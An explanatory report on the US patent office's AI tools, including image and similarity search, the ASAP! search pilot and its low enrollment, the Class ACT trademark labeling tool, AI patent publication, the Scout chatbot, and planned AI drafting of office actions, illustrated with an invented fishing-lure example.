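Text search is of little help with design patents, which protect how a product looks. In July 2025, the office introduced DesignVision, which compares the images in a design application with those in design patents, trademarks and industrial designs. An examiner could give it a drawing of a lure with an unusual fin and get back a list of similar shapes. The office said it might later give the tool to other examiners (USPTO, 2025).

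OBWB doubts that DesignVision would work well for utility patents, which depend on function. Two lures can look identical while only one has a water-activated switch, and the same circuit can appear in two very different drawings.

To fill that gap, the office asked companies in May 2026 for information about another tool, AI image search for both design and utility applications. FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* quotes the office as saying that relying only on text or classification is "no longer sufficient" for highly visual applications. Aaron Capron, a patent lawyer and former examiner, told FedScoop that some large language models have trouble with patent figures, partly because people draft them in so many ways.

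In *Opening Statement by Director Squires before the House Judiciary* (March 2026), Squires said that AI tools would become examiners' "super-powers" and supply them with "a cadre of agents". With Similarity Search, an agent could run one query emphasizing the lamp and another emphasizing the switch, which would probably bring up the life-jacket lamp. But the agent would still miss the catalog page unless the office also gave it access to non-patent sources.

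### The automated search pilot

The office also tried sending AI search results directly to applicants through the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program, or ASAP!, which opened on 20 October 2025. Applicants normally learn what prior art the office has found from the first action, after waiting more than a year and a half. In the pilot, they received a list of documents before an examiner took up the case.

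The USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), a Federal Register notice, sets out the pilot's rules. Applicants had to petition on the day they filed, and only new utility applications qualified, not follow-ups to earlier ones. After staff had processed the application and granted the petition, an internal AI tool used the application's description, claims, abstract and CPC classification to search US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents.

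The office then sent the applicant a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The list gave each document's number, date, inventor and classification, along with a search string for retrieving the US documents. The rules did not require the office to explain why a document was relevant, so the applicant or a lawyer had to read each one to find out.

Applicants did not have to reply. An applicant who found the lighted lure on the list could narrow the claims before examination, which might avoid a rejection. Applicants could also ask the office to delay examination, or abandon the application and get some of the fees back. The USPTO said in its launch announcement that it wanted to "foster common ground" with applicants from the start.

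An early list of prior art could shorten the queue. If some applicants withdrew, examiners would have more time for other cases, and better claims might need fewer rounds of correspondence. But examiners had no duty to cite the listed documents unless they relied on them in a rejection. An inventor could narrow the claims to avoid a listed document and then receive a rejection based on a different patent.

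OBWB found it unclear whether the pilot used Similarity Search. It almost certainly used that or a closely related tool, because Squires said the pilot ran on the office's internal AI patent search tool, and the office describes the same inputs and training data for the pilot and Similarity Search. The important difference is that no examiner emphasized a passage or ruled out a field in the pilot. In the invented example above, the pilot's applicant would have received the first ranking, with the life-jacket lamp at the bottom.

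### Low enrollment

The pilot began with places for at least 1,600 applications, or 200 in each technology center that handles utility patents. Large companies paid a petition fee of $450 and small ones $180, according to Miller Canfield, a law firm. In March 2026 the office doubled the target to 3,200 and waived the fee for petitions filed from 23 March. On 16 April, four days before the deadline, it extended the pilot to 1 June, saying it needed more information to evaluate the program (USPTO, 2026).

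By then the office had received only 169 petitions and granted 76, according to *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (Werber, 2026). That is about one petition a day, compared with around 1,300 new applications, though many of those were not eligible. The office would have had to grant 68 petitions a day to fill the remaining places by 1 June.

Some of the other 93 petitions were probably still waiting for a decision, because the office decided on each one only after the initial processing of the application. If a petition broke the eligibility rules, the office dismissed it and did not let the applicant correct it.

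The pilot is now closed. The April counts are the latest available, and the office does not appear to have published an evaluation. OBWB wrote afterward that little information had come out and that the office had probably closed the pilot for lack of interest.

Low enrollment shows mainly what applicants expected from the pilot, not how well the search worked. Applicants had to decide on the filing date, before they could see any results for their own invention. They could see few results for anyone else's, because most applications stay confidential for 18 months. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* comes close to blaming the low enrollment on poor search results when it suggests that practitioners "are not yet convinced" that the quality of the results justifies taking part.

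Applicants had several reasons to expect little from the search, some of which would apply even if it were excellent. Borella (2026), writing on the patent law blog Patent Docs, called the fee a real deterrent for applicants who saw only a questionable benefit. He added that they would presumably want to review the documents on the list, which costs more if a lawyer does it. Waiving the fee did not reduce the cost of that review.

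Timing was another problem. Miller Canfield compared the pilot with a search done before filing, when an inventor can still change the whole application. An inventor who learns about the life-jacket lamp before filing can add a description of a circuit that makes the lamp flash faster at depth, and then claim it. After filing, the inventor can narrow the claims only to something the application already describes, so it is too late to claim the circuit if the application never mentions it.

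Some lawyers also worried about paperwork. US applicants have a duty to tell the office about prior art they know to be important. In a comment on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool* (2025), one reader argued that a lawyer could hardly ignore ten documents picked out by the office's own tool, and would have to submit them formally, perhaps for an extra fee. The office told applicants on its web page *Automated Search Pilot Program* that they did not need to list the documents separately. But it said an examiner would not necessarily consider them in a later related application unless the applicant submitted them, so an applicant planning a family of patents might still have faced the extra work.

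### Complaints about the results

The most detailed complaint comes from an anonymous patent lawyer who commented on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The lawyer reported having one of the five petitions granted in Technology Center 3700, which covers mechanical engineering among other fields. The client had hoped to avoid one or two office actions by amending the claims early. They received ten documents, of which the lawyer considered three "at best tangentially relevant" and said the other seven "missed the mark by miles". Those seven had structures too different to show that the claims lacked novelty and came from fields too distant to support an obviousness rejection.

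Other complaints came from people who seemed to have inside knowledge of the office. In October 2025, a commenter who claimed to be an examiner wrote that a Google Patents search would give results twice as good as the internal tool's, and offered to run the tool for free for any lawyer with a pending application. Another commenter said in April 2026 that examiners had repeatedly told management the AI search was ineffective. Nobody has publicly confirmed who these commenters are.

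The office does not appear to have answered the lawyer or the other commenters directly. Its general position is that the tool supplements other searches and that examiners judge the results. That is a reasonable answer for examiners, who can discard a bad list and search again. It is a weaker answer for the pilot, where applicants received a list that no examiner had judged. The office planned to collect feedback from participants, so the lawyer may also have been able to complain that way.

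The lawyer's account is useful because it describes an actual result, but it doesn't show that the search failed. If an invention is really new, even a perfect search will return ten documents that are not very close to it. Proof of a failure would be a more relevant patent that was in the collection but that the tool missed, and the lawyer did not mention one. The examiner's own search may settle the question when the first action arrives. If the examiner also finds nothing close, that would suggest the invention is new, which would be good for the client.

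The complaint may also be unrepresentative, because people who are satisfied with a search seldom write about it under a news article, and the lawyer's case is one of 76. Even so, it fits a known weakness of similarity search. When nobody tells the system which part of an invention matters, it can return documents on the same general subject that lack that part.

### How the office could find out

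A better test would compare the AI's list with the documents that examiners eventually use to reject claims. If the top ten results often include one of those documents, the tool is finding useful prior art. The office could measure this only roughly with 76 applications. If the tool succeeded in half of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The eight technology centers would average fewer than ten applications each, too few to tell whether the tool works better for chemistry than for mechanical devices.

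The pilot's effect on applicants will take longer to measure. At the current average wait, an application filed in October 2025 would get its first action around the middle of 2027. Until then, the office can count how many applicants amended or withdrew, but it can't know whether the early amendments prevented rejections. This wait partly explains why there is no full evaluation in late 2026. The office promised to evaluate outcomes where applicable, although GAO found in 2025 that it had not done so for half of its past pilots.

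The office can evaluate Similarity Search without waiting for the pilot. Examiners must now record every Similarity Search they run for an application, so the office should have hundreds of thousands of lists of results to compare with the documents cited in rejections. Lawyers can also check individual cases, because the results appear in the search notes of published applications, but they can't run the tool themselves. Commerce OIG criticized the office for not releasing the AI search features to the public, although the office had announced that it would and a law requires public access to its search systems.

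The comparison could be biased because examiners see the AI's list before they write a rejection, and they may cite a document because it was at the top even when a better one was further down. The office could avoid this by having some examiners search without the tool, then checking what the tool would have found. It could also test the tool on old applications, but the tool's models were trained on past citations, so the office would have to make sure the training data didn't include the citations from those applications.

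To learn whether AI search shortens examination, the office would also have to record the hours examiners spend. It could first give the enhanced tools to half of the examiners in an art unit, then compare how long both groups spend searching and how often a later search finds prior art they missed. The results would help the office decide how many hours, if any, to take off an examiner's allotment.

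## AI for clerical work: classifying trademarks and publishing patents

The office has gone further with AI in clerical work than in searching for prior art. In March 2026 it began using what it calls an AI agent to classify trademark applications, and in December it asked companies for AI that could prepare patents for publication. Neither task uses patent examiners' time, so automating them would do little to shorten the queue for a first action. But the trademark tool already handles tens of thousands of applications a month, which makes it the best example so far of the office handing a whole task to AI.

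### How the office classifies a trademark

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that tells buyers which company a product comes from. The USPTO registers trademarks as well as granting patents, and a separate staff of lawyers, called examining attorneys, decides on trademark applications. They have to refuse a mark that buyers would probably confuse with an earlier one, so they search the earlier applications. Businesses search the same records before they choose a name.

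Suppose the inventor of the lighted fishing lure wants to sell it as LITE BYTE, with a logo of a fish leaping at a star. A search for "light bite" could miss the name because of its spelling, and a word search can't find a picture. The office therefore adds labels that make each record easier to search. Before 2026, a pre-examination team added these labels by hand, according to *How AI Is Changing Trademark Examination at the USPTO* (2026), an article by GleanMark, a company that sells trademark searches.

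On 19 March 2026, the USPTO (2026) announced that an AI tool, the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool (Class ACT), would do the labeling. The tool now has four outputs.

| Output | What it records | For the lure |
|---|---|---|
| International class | Which of 45 standard categories the goods or services belong to | Class 28, which includes fishing tackle |
| Design search code | A number for each visual element in the logo | One code for the fish and one for the star |
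| Pseudo mark | The ordinary spelling of an unusual name | LIGHT BITE |
| Mark description and color claim | What the mark looks like, and which colors are part of it | A silver fish leaping toward a yellow star |

The first three outputs go into the office's records. The USPTO said that employees still review them but that examining attorneys and the public can use them almost instantly. Previously, an employee had to label a record before anyone could search it properly.

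The fourth output is suggested text for the applicant's description, which the applicant can edit or delete. The office planned to add this feature to its online filing system on 23 April, according to the USPTO's *Trademarks introduces AI features to make your experience easier* (2026). In slides from March, the USPTO (2026) explained that it often has to tell applicants to amend their descriptions, and that the suggestion shows inexperienced applicants an example of the right format. If it works, examining attorneys will need to request fewer of these corrections.

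Class ACT may not be an agent in the sense of choosing its own steps. A program that asked a language model the same four questions about every application could produce the same outputs. A fixed routine would probably suit this job better than an agent, because the steps never change and the office could test each one separately.

### Five months and five seconds

Class ACT had processed more than 67,000 filings by 29 April, about six weeks after its release. At a webinar that day, Greg Dodson, a deputy commissioner for trademarks, described the change as "5 months into 5 seconds", according to Snell & Wilmer. He also said the trademark side had been doing almost nothing with AI the previous fall.

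The two numbers measure different things. An employee can label a logo quickly, and the office blamed the delay on a surge in applications, so nearly all of the five months must have been time in a queue. The five seconds is how long the tool works on one application. A fair comparison would use the time until an employee has checked the labels, but the office has not published that figure.

Even so, people who search the records are better off. Suppose another tackle company had searched for fish logos two months after the inventor filed. It could have missed the LITE BYTE logo, printed a similar one on its packaging, and learned of the conflict only when an examining attorney refused its application. If Class ACT adds the right codes within minutes, the company can find the logo before it pays for packaging.

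Labeling is one of several steps in processing an application, and applicants' total wait has not fallen by anywhere near five months. The USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (2026) gives these averages.

| Average wait for a trademark | Fiscal 2025 | First half of fiscal 2026 | Goal for fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 5.6 months | 4.45 months | 4 months |
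| Final outcome | 11.7 months | 10.03 months | 9 months |

In the first half of fiscal 2026, applicants waited an average of less than five months for a first action, so a five-month labeling step can't have held up every application. Some applications probably needed no labels, such as one for an ordinary word where the applicant had already picked the class. Others may have waited for labels and for an examining attorney at the same time. If the wait for an attorney was longer, eliminating the wait for labels wouldn't have brought an earlier first action. The office's goal also suggests that faster labeling would shorten the overall wait only slightly. In May, with Class ACT already running, the office was still aiming for four months by fiscal 2028, less than half a month below the average at the time.

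Nor did Class ACT cause much of the improvement in the table. The first half of the fiscal year ended on 31 March, 12 days after the launch, and the wait for a first action had already fallen by 25% in fiscal 2025. The examining attorneys' output is a more likely cause. In March 2026 they completed first actions on a record 103,730 classes, while applicants filed 83,577 new ones, according to the USPTO. (The office counts by class because one application can cover several.)

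### The missing error rate

The office describes Class ACT's accuracy as "high" but does not appear to have published an error rate. Its later update, the USPTO's *Head of the class*, again says that the wait fell from months to minutes, but does not say how often the labels were wrong. It reports that the tool had analyzed 250,000 applications by about July 2026. Applicants were filing around 72,000 classes a month in the first half of the fiscal year. One application can cover several classes, so 250,000 applications would be at least three and a half months' worth. That suggests the office runs the tool on most new applications and some of the old queue.

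The office could easily find this out by counting how often employees change a label, since they already review the labels. It publishes similar figures for its lawyers. In fiscal 2025, 96.3% of examining attorneys' first actions met its quality standard, according to the USPTO's *Trademark quality improves as inventory falls below 350,000*.

If Class ACT mislabeled even 2% of the first 250,000 applications, 5,000 would be wrong. An unnecessary code for a boat would do little harm, since it would only add an irrelevant logo to some search results. A missing code for the fish is worse, because the logo then doesn't appear in a search for fish. Reviewers are also more likely to overlook a missing code, since every code they can see is correct. The image search that the office opened to the public in April reduces this risk, because people can upload a picture and look for similar marks without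 relying on the codes.

### Publishing patents

The office must publish most patent applications 18 months after the earliest filing date, and it publishes each patent when the patent is granted. Before publication, somebody has to convert the applicant's text and drawings into a standard format that people can read and computers can search. The office relied on outside contractors for much of this work until 2025, when it first processed applications for publication in-house. It said the change would lower contract costs, improve data security and remove a "single point of failure".

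On 1 December 2026, the office published a request for information asking companies what AI they could offer to bring all patent publication in-house. Will (2026), in *USPTO researching AI-driven patent publication modernization*, reports that the office wants to start with published applications, about 450,000 a year. It would then add about 325,000 granted patents and 25,000 certificates of correction, which fix mistakes in issued patents.

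About 40% of applications contain material that needs special coding because of its format or content, which the office calls a "significant challenge". That would be around 180,000 published applications a year, too many to treat as exceptions and leave to employees. The request includes tables and equations among the things a tool must convert accurately. If the lure application included a table of flash rates at different depths, software that shifted one column would publish the wrong rate for every depth. In an equation, a lost superscript turns 10² into 102. A reader might not notice either mistake, because the result still looks like a normal table or equation.

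The request tells vendors to use "Super Intelligence (SI)", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and doesn't mean a system more capable than people. It sets several conditions:

- The AI must be American-built, work with the office's existing systems and meet its security requirements.
- Vendors must monitor the model for bias and for drift, meaning a change in its performance over time.
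- The office keeps the rights to the data, algorithms, code and "agentic 'IP'", all of which must stay in the United States.

The condition on rights would make it easier for the office to change suppliers later, which fits its reasons for moving the work in-house. It could also put off companies with an existing product, because they would not want to give up the code they sell to other customers. The office says it would accept a commercial product or one still in development, so it may have to negotiate over the rights.

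Before this request, the office planned to award Data Conversion Laboratory $5.9 million to modernize publication, but it recently canceled the award. Companies have until 8 January 2027 to reply to the new request, and only those the office considers qualified will be able to bid. The office has more freedom in how it buys than most federal agencies, according to Wilkers (2026), in *Patent office seeks AI tools to automate hundreds of thousands of patent*. It has not yet chosen a supplier, and it can still only hope to save time or money.

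Faster publication would hardly change how long applicants wait for a decision, because most applications are still waiting for a first action at 18 months, when they are due to be published. Automation might shorten the time between the applicant's final payment and the printed patent. It could also help examiners if it reduces errors in the published text, which their search tools rely on. If the office publishes a garbled table, a later examiner may miss a relevant flash rate in it.

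### Why judging a claim is harder to automate

Class ACT picks two of its labels, the international class and the design code, from fixed lists. Fishing tackle, for example, belongs in class 28 whoever owns the brand. An examiner deciding whether the lure is obvious also reaches a yes or a no, but first has to choose which old patents to combine and explain in their own words why a skilled person would have put a life-jacket switch in a lure.

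Clerical answers are also easy to check. Anyone can see the fish in the logo. An employee can compare a published table with the one the applicant filed, and software can help by flagging any number that differs. Patentability is harder to check because trained people often disagree about it, even when they have the same documents. In 2025 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board fully reversed the examiner in about 29% of the appeals it decided, and the applicant won at least in part in about 37%, according to *Introducing Data* (ncassell, 2026), a post from the law firm acuityIP. Applicants tend to appeal the rejections they think they can overturn, so these figures don't show how often examiners are wrong across all cases. But the disagreement makes an AI tool harder to test, because the office would have to decide whose answer counts as correct before it could score the tool's answers on obviousness.

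Clerical mistakes are usually easy to fix. An employee can replace a wrong design code in seconds, and the applicant may never know. In examination, by contrast, a wrongly granted patent can keep competitors out of a market for years unless one of them pays to challenge it, and a mistaken rejection can lead the applicant to file a request for continued examination (RCE) or give up part of the claim. Publication errors can be more serious than a wrong code, especially in a granted patent, where a missing word in a claim can change what the patent appears to cover. The office issues about one certificate of correction for every 13 patents it grants. Some of these fix applicants' mistakes, but the share that fix the office's mistakes should fall if the new software works well.

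These differences help explain why the office let Class ACT label applications before an employee had checked them, while in April 2026 it still barred patent examiners from using generative AI for official examination. But the line between clerical work and judgment is not always clear. The pseudo mark for LITE BYTE could be LIGHT BITE or LIGHT BYTE, and a careful employee might enter both. Some parts of examination are also easy to check. If a rejection quotes an old patent, software can confirm that the words appear there, but the examiner still has to decide whether they describe a switch that closes when water touches it.

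## The AI tool for analysing claims and drafting office actions

Examiners spend 20 hours on an average application. Besides searching, they spend ten to twelve of those hours reading it, interpreting the claims, writing office actions and dealing with the applicant's replies. The patent office hopes that generative AI can shorten much of this work. If a tool saved a quarter of the ten to twelve hours, after allowing for the time spent checking its output, an examiner could finish about 14% to 18% more applications.

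By September 2026 the office had only parts of this tool, a general-purpose chatbot and software that summarizes applications. It was still planning the part that drafts office actions.

### The office's own chatbot

The office's initial policy, set out in a 2023 memo, barred staff from using generative AI programs such as ChatGPT or Claude for work tasks outside a test environment, according to PYMNTS's *US Patent Office Bans In-House GenAI Use*. Staff also could not use anything the programs produced.

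The office then built its own chatbot, Scout. The name comes from "searching, consolidating, outlining and understanding", according to Washington Technology, and more than 200 people were using it by June 2025. In slides from that month, the USPTO (2025) listed three uses: searching the examination manual, analyzing software code, and considering problems under section 112, which requires a full description and clear claims.

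The USPTO's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Unified Generative AI Platform* (2025) describes how Scout works. Employees can type a question, or upload a document and ask about its contents. They can also open workspaces the office has set up for particular purposes, such as answering questions about the manual. Jamie Holcombe, then the office's Chief Information Officer, said in August 2025 that new examiners could ask Scout about procedure "without having to bother their supervisory patent examiner", MeriTalk reported.

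Scout relies on other companies' language models. OBWB describes a menu where the user picks a version of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT. The firm also wrote that only administrative staff could use the section 112, manual and code features, so the help Holcombe described may have reached new examiners later than he expected.

### What the office asked vendors for

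On 4 June 2025, the office also asked companies what AI they could offer for examination, and gave them until 24 June to reply. According to Filewrapper's *USPTO Seeking to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Assist with Patent Examination* (2025), the AI would search for prior art, compare the results with the claims, and note where each part of a claim appeared in those results. It would then write a report in the form of an international search report or a US office action. A system that did all of this from one instruction would be an agent.

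The office's slides also describe a more modest tool, which would write a complete office action from the examiner's notes. For the fishing lure, the examiner might enter "the lighted lure shows everything except the switch, and the life-jacket lamp shows the switch". The examiner would already have done the search and made the decision, so the tool would save only writing time. But its mistakes would be easier to notice, because the examiner would know what the office action should say.

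The office would consider only US companies and individuals, wanted low-cost or free solutions, and would keep the rights to any models and source code developed in response. The request was market research, so it did not commit the office to buying anything. Fifteen months later, the office still described drafting office actions as a future capability.

### Which tool the supervisors tried

From July to September 2025, the last quarter of the fiscal year, the office gave supervisory patent examiners a generative AI tool to get their feedback and to learn whether it could save time and improve quality. Snell & Wilmer, whose account of an April 2026 webinar is the main public source on the trial, calls the tool "USPTO-approved" but does not name it.

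The AI tool for analysing claims and drafting office actions was probably Scout. The patent office planned to release a beta version in late summer 2025, and one of Scout's first uses was a legal test that supervisors apply. In October, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) described Scout as a platform for helping examiners with analysis and drafting.

The dates leave some doubt about whether supervisors used Scout. Holcombe expected it to get its security authorization in September or October, and the privacy assessment has a signature dated 29 October, after the quarter had ended. Supervisors could have used a test version before then, or something else. Stanford Law School's *Patent Examiners Lead, Tools Support* (2026), an announcement for a talk by Schindler in August 2026, refers to the office's "examination-specific AI tool". That could be a version of Scout set up for examination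 or a separate product.

The office does not appear to have published the supervisors' feedback. Supervisors were a sensible first group because they know what a good office action looks like. But they mostly review other people's work, so the trial probably showed little about how much time a full-time examiner would save.

### What changed after April 2026

At the time of the webinar on 29 April 2026, the office did not allow patent examiners to use generative AI for official examination. All trademark examining attorneys have had access to Scout since 1 July, according to the USPTO. The number of Scout users across the office also grew quickly. MeriTalk reported about 2,000 to 3,000 users during what Deborah Stephens, Holcombe's successor, called a "slow roll beta".

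On 23 September, Stephens gave a higher figure of more than 7,000 Scout users. *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reports that Stephens also counted more than 20 AI capabilities, but that total seems to cover the whole office. The user count is more informative about examination because patent examiners make up most of the office's staff. It would be hard to reach 7,000 users without some of them, although contractors can use Scout too.

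Stephens also said that an AI plugin had summarized more than 100,000 applications for patent examiners. That is about ten weeks' worth of first actions at the current rate. The plugin almost certainly uses generative AI, now the usual way to produce summaries, so the April ban no longer keeps the technology entirely out of examiners' work. The office may have relaxed the ban, or it may treat a summary as background reading outside official examination.

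A summary can easily affect the decision. If it described the lure as "a fishing lure with an internal lamp" and left out the water-activated switch, an examiner might first search for the wrong thing. Reading the claims should correct this, but an examiner who trusts the summary may read them less carefully.

Stephens listed drafting office actions, for both patents and trademarks, among the tools the office was still considering. Four weeks later, Schindler made the statement about agents and one-year review that Graham reported in October. The office's newest request to vendors, from December, is about publishing patents, so it does not show that a drafting tool is any closer.

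### The planned functions

At the April webinar, the office described functions that cover nearly every part of an examiner's analysis.

| Function | What the AI would produce | Example for the lure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim interpretation | An outline of what the terms cover | Whether "lamp" includes a chemical light stick |
| Invention summary | A short account linked to passages in the application | "The lamp turns on in water (paragraph 12)" |
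| Priority dates | The chain of earlier applications and the date that applies to the claims | Whether the first application already described a flashing lamp |
| Claim mapping | A table matching parts of a claim to passages in the prior art | Where an old patent shows a hollow body |
| Obviousness | Combinations of documents, with a reason for combining them | Why a designer would put a life-jacket switch in a lure |
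| Eligibility | A step-by-step analysis under section 101 | Whether a claim covers only the fact that fish swim toward light |
| Description gaps | Possible problems under section 112 | A lamp "of pleasing brightness" |

Claim interpretation comes first because the other steps depend on it. Examiners give a claim its broadest reasonable interpretation, the widest meaning its words can sensibly have in light of the specification. An AI that read "lamp" too narrowly would carry the mistake into the mapping and the obviousness analysis.

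The priority date determines which documents count as prior art. Suppose the inventor filed a first application in March 2024 and a fuller one in March 2025, and a competitor independently described a lure with a flashing lamp in a magazine in September 2024. If the first application described the lamp, the inventor's claim to it can keep the March 2024 date and the article generally doesn't count. If the inventor only added the lamp in 2025, the article counts. An AI tool could easily list the dates of both applications, but someone still has to decide whether the first one really described the lamp.

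To decide whether a claim is eligible for a patent, an examiner checks whether it is directed to something a patent can't cover, such as an abstract idea. If it is, the examiner asks whether the rest of the claim adds enough to make it eligible anyway. AI can set out these steps and fill in the relevant claim language, but the hard part is deciding how much the rest of the claim must add.

The office planned to test these functions over the following 12 months in narrow pilots designed by examiners. It would start with claim interpretation, invention summaries, claim mapping, and the analysis of eligibility and of support in the description. The starting list did not include obviousness, which takes more judgment than most of the other functions. It also did not include priority dates, which is more surprising because anyone can check a list of earlier filings against the office's records.

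Applicants' lawyers see possible benefits. Snell & Wilmer expect clearer claim interpretations and better citations in first actions, which should reduce unnecessary correspondence. OBWB suggests that examiners who understand the technology better might also need fewer interviews. But Schindler explained the one-year figure by saying that examiners could pick up the phone and talk. Both could be right if examiners held fewer calls for lawyers to explain the invention and more calls about amendments.

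### A worked example

This example and its two patents are invented. The claim has three parts: "a fishing lure with a hollow body, a lamp inside the body, and a switch that closes when water touches it". The search has found one patent on a lighted lure with a hand-operated switch and another on a life-jacket lamp that turns on in water. An agent reads both and produces this table.

| Part of the claim | Passage found | Agent's conclusion |
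|---|---|---|
| Hollow body | Lighted lure, column 2: "Two molded shells enclose an air chamber." | Shown |
| Lamp inside the body | Lighted lure, column 3: "Lamp 20 is fixed at the tail of the body." | Shown |
| Switch that closes when water touches it | Life-jacket lamp, paragraph 14: "Water between contacts 8 operates switch 9." | Shown |

From the table, the agent drafts a rejection:

> Claim 1 is rejected under section 103 as obvious. The lighted lure has a hollow body (column 2) with a lamp inside (column 3), but its switch is hand-operated. The life-jacket lamp has a switch that closes when water touches it (paragraph 14). Using this switch in the lure would have been obvious because it would make the battery last longer.

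The draft looks convincing, and all three quotations are real passages from the two patents. But only the hollow body survives a proper check.

The agent misread the passage about the switch. According to the next sentence of paragraph 14, switch 9 opens in water, which disconnects the lamp from its charger. The switch that turns on the lamp is described in paragraph 22, and it closes in water. The examiner can fix the error by citing paragraph 22 instead, but only after reading past the quoted sentence.

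The lamp is a more serious problem. The phrase "at the tail of the body" could mean inside or outside, but the drawing shows the lamp clipped to the outside, so neither patent shows a lamp inside a lure's hollow body. The examiner has to find another document, explain why moving the lamp inside would have been obvious, or drop the rejection.

The reason for combining the patents also lacks support, because neither one mentions battery life. The law does not require a document to state the reason, but in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court still called for an explained reason to combine known elements, even as it allowed common sense in judging obviousness. An examiner might defend the agent's reason by saying that a lamp that switches off out of the water uses less power. The examiner would also have to show that a lure designer would have had reason to look at life-jacket lamps.

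If the examiner sent out the draft unchanged, the applicant's lawyer would probably notice that the lamp was on the outside and say so in the reply. The examiner would then have to withdraw the rejection or write a new one. That would delay the applicant by several months and use up some of the hours that the agent had saved the examiner.

The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose the lighted lure did have an internal lamp, but the agent overlooked the page describing it and marked that part "not found" in the table. The examiner might then allow the claim. The applicant would have no reason to object, and competitors usually take no part at this stage, so the error could stay hidden until someone challenged the patent.

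Checking three rows takes a few minutes, but a real application can have 20 claims, and a table for them could easily have 60 rows. At three minutes a row, checking it would take three hours, as much as the tool would save if it cut non-search time by a quarter. An examiner without AI would also spend some of that time finding the passages, so the tool could still save time overall. The patent office would have to measure the difference in its pilots.

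### The examiner as author

According to Snell & Wilmer, four conditions for the examiners' tool are "not negotiable":

- The examiner remains the author of record and makes the final decision.
- Every AI suggestion is traceable to specific sources.
- The tool runs in a secure, authorized environment.
- The system is explainable and auditable.

Every office action carries an examiner's name and an authorized signature, which identify the author of record. It is much harder to establish whether the person who signed it made the decision, because an examiner who agrees with a good draft after an hour's checking can send out exactly the same text as one who approves it unread.

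Examiners are most tempted to skip the check when they are short of time. GAO warned in November 2026 that the effort to cut the backlog puts examination quality at risk. OBWB notes that examiners and applicants' lawyers both have to do more work in less time, and says newer ones in particular need to avoid relying too much on AI. The primary examiner who approves a new examiner's work could also trust the citations and miss the same errors.

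The applicant would have little chance of finding out. An applicant can dispute a rejection and appeal it, but the appeal concerns the evidence and the reasoning, not how long the examiner spent on them. US courts generally do not allow parties to question examiners about how they reached a decision. The office and the examiner who signed therefore remain legally responsible, whatever the AI contributed, and the applicant has the same remedy as for any other mistake.

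Lawyers who leave AI output unchecked face a more direct penalty than examiners do. On 27 August 2026, the office published an order reprimanding a California patent attorney whose chart on the meaning of a patent's claims contained citations that AI had invented. Nikolaidis (2026) explains in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* that the false citations were to the patent's own record, not to court cases. The office had already issued its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) for lawyers and others who use AI in their filings. An examiner who signed a draft with the same fault would answer mainly to a supervisor.

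The office could still test whether examiners read the drafts. Its software could record how long a draft was open and which cited pages the examiner opened. An examiner who signs a ten-page draft after two minutes cannot have checked it. The number of edits is a weaker sign, because a good draft may need none. The most direct test would be to plant errors like the external lamp in some pilot drafts and count how many the examiners catch.

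### Tracing a draft to its sources

Software can check much of the second condition by confirming that the cited patent exists, that the quoted words appear in it and that the page number is right. This would catch invented citations like those in the attorney's chart. The office's search tool already does something similar for its own results. According to the USPTO's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Patent Search AI (PSAI)* (2026), it shows examiners the excerpts that best match the application, and its models do not generate text.

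But a traceable statement can still be false, as all three quotations in the worked example would have passed this check. To find the other errors, someone has to read the surrounding text and look at the drawing. The office could measure how often cited passages support the statements by having experienced examiners review a random sample of citations.

Some suggestions have no single source. For example, "not found" is a conclusion about a whole document, and a reason to combine two patents may rest on ordinary knowledge. The office must decide whether the tool should leave those parts blank or mark them as needing the examiner's own reasoning. Marking them seems more useful because it would point examiners to the weakest parts of the draft.

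### Keeping unpublished applications secret

An inventor who withdraws an application before the office publishes it can often keep the invention as a trade secret. A leak would remove that option and give competitors an early look at what the inventor is developing.

The privacy assessment for the search tool lists the exposure of unpublished patent information as the potential threat. Even a search query can be sensitive, because someone who obtained the query for the lure along with its application number might be able to work out what the inventor had claimed.

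The office has published more detail on security than on the other three conditions. Scout's assessment allows for patent information that the office has not made public, and lists these protections:

- The models cannot learn from the office's data, so one applicant's invention should not turn up in an answer about another's.
- Only the employee who entered the information and the system's administrators can see it.
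- The office encrypts the data, keeps a record of access and reviews that record every quarter.
- The models run in a cloud environment covered by FedRAMP, the federal program that sets security standards for cloud services.

These protections are strong as described, but the description comes from the office's own assessment of its system, and applicants cannot check it. Applicants also cannot keep their applications out of Scout. The assessment says this is because Scout is not the system that first receives their information.

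Scout has a web search feature, which early trademark users helped the office improve. A patent examiner's agent that searches the web would need further limits, because it could send the wording of an unpublished claim to a search engine outside the secure environment. Examiners already have to keep such details out of their own internet searches, and an agent that writes its own queries would have to follow the same rule. The office could check this by searching the agent's outgoing queries for phrases from unpublished claims.

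The risk would grow if examination became faster. If examiners reached applications within six months of filing, many more than now would still be secret at the first office action.

### Reconstructing how the AI was used

Auditing a draft would require a record of the documents the AI received, the instructions, the model and version, the original draft, and the examiner's changes. The model and version are especially important because Scout offers a choice of models, so two examiners could ask the same question and get different answers.

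Scout already keeps an audit trail, but the privacy assessment describes it as a way to detect unauthorized access. A record of who opened a file and when does not show why a rejection cites one paragraph instead of another. The assessment's section on accuracy covers security controls and the user's duty to enter accurate information, but not errors in the models' answers.

Scout automatically removes what users enter once the retention period ends. A patent can last 20 years, and a competitor may not challenge it until late in its term. If the office wants to be able to investigate old mistakes, it will have to keep the AI records for about as long as the patent lasts.

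"Explainable" is harder to define. A language model can always write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what led to the answer. A list of passages and the assumed meaning of each claim term would be more useful to an examiner, who can check both.

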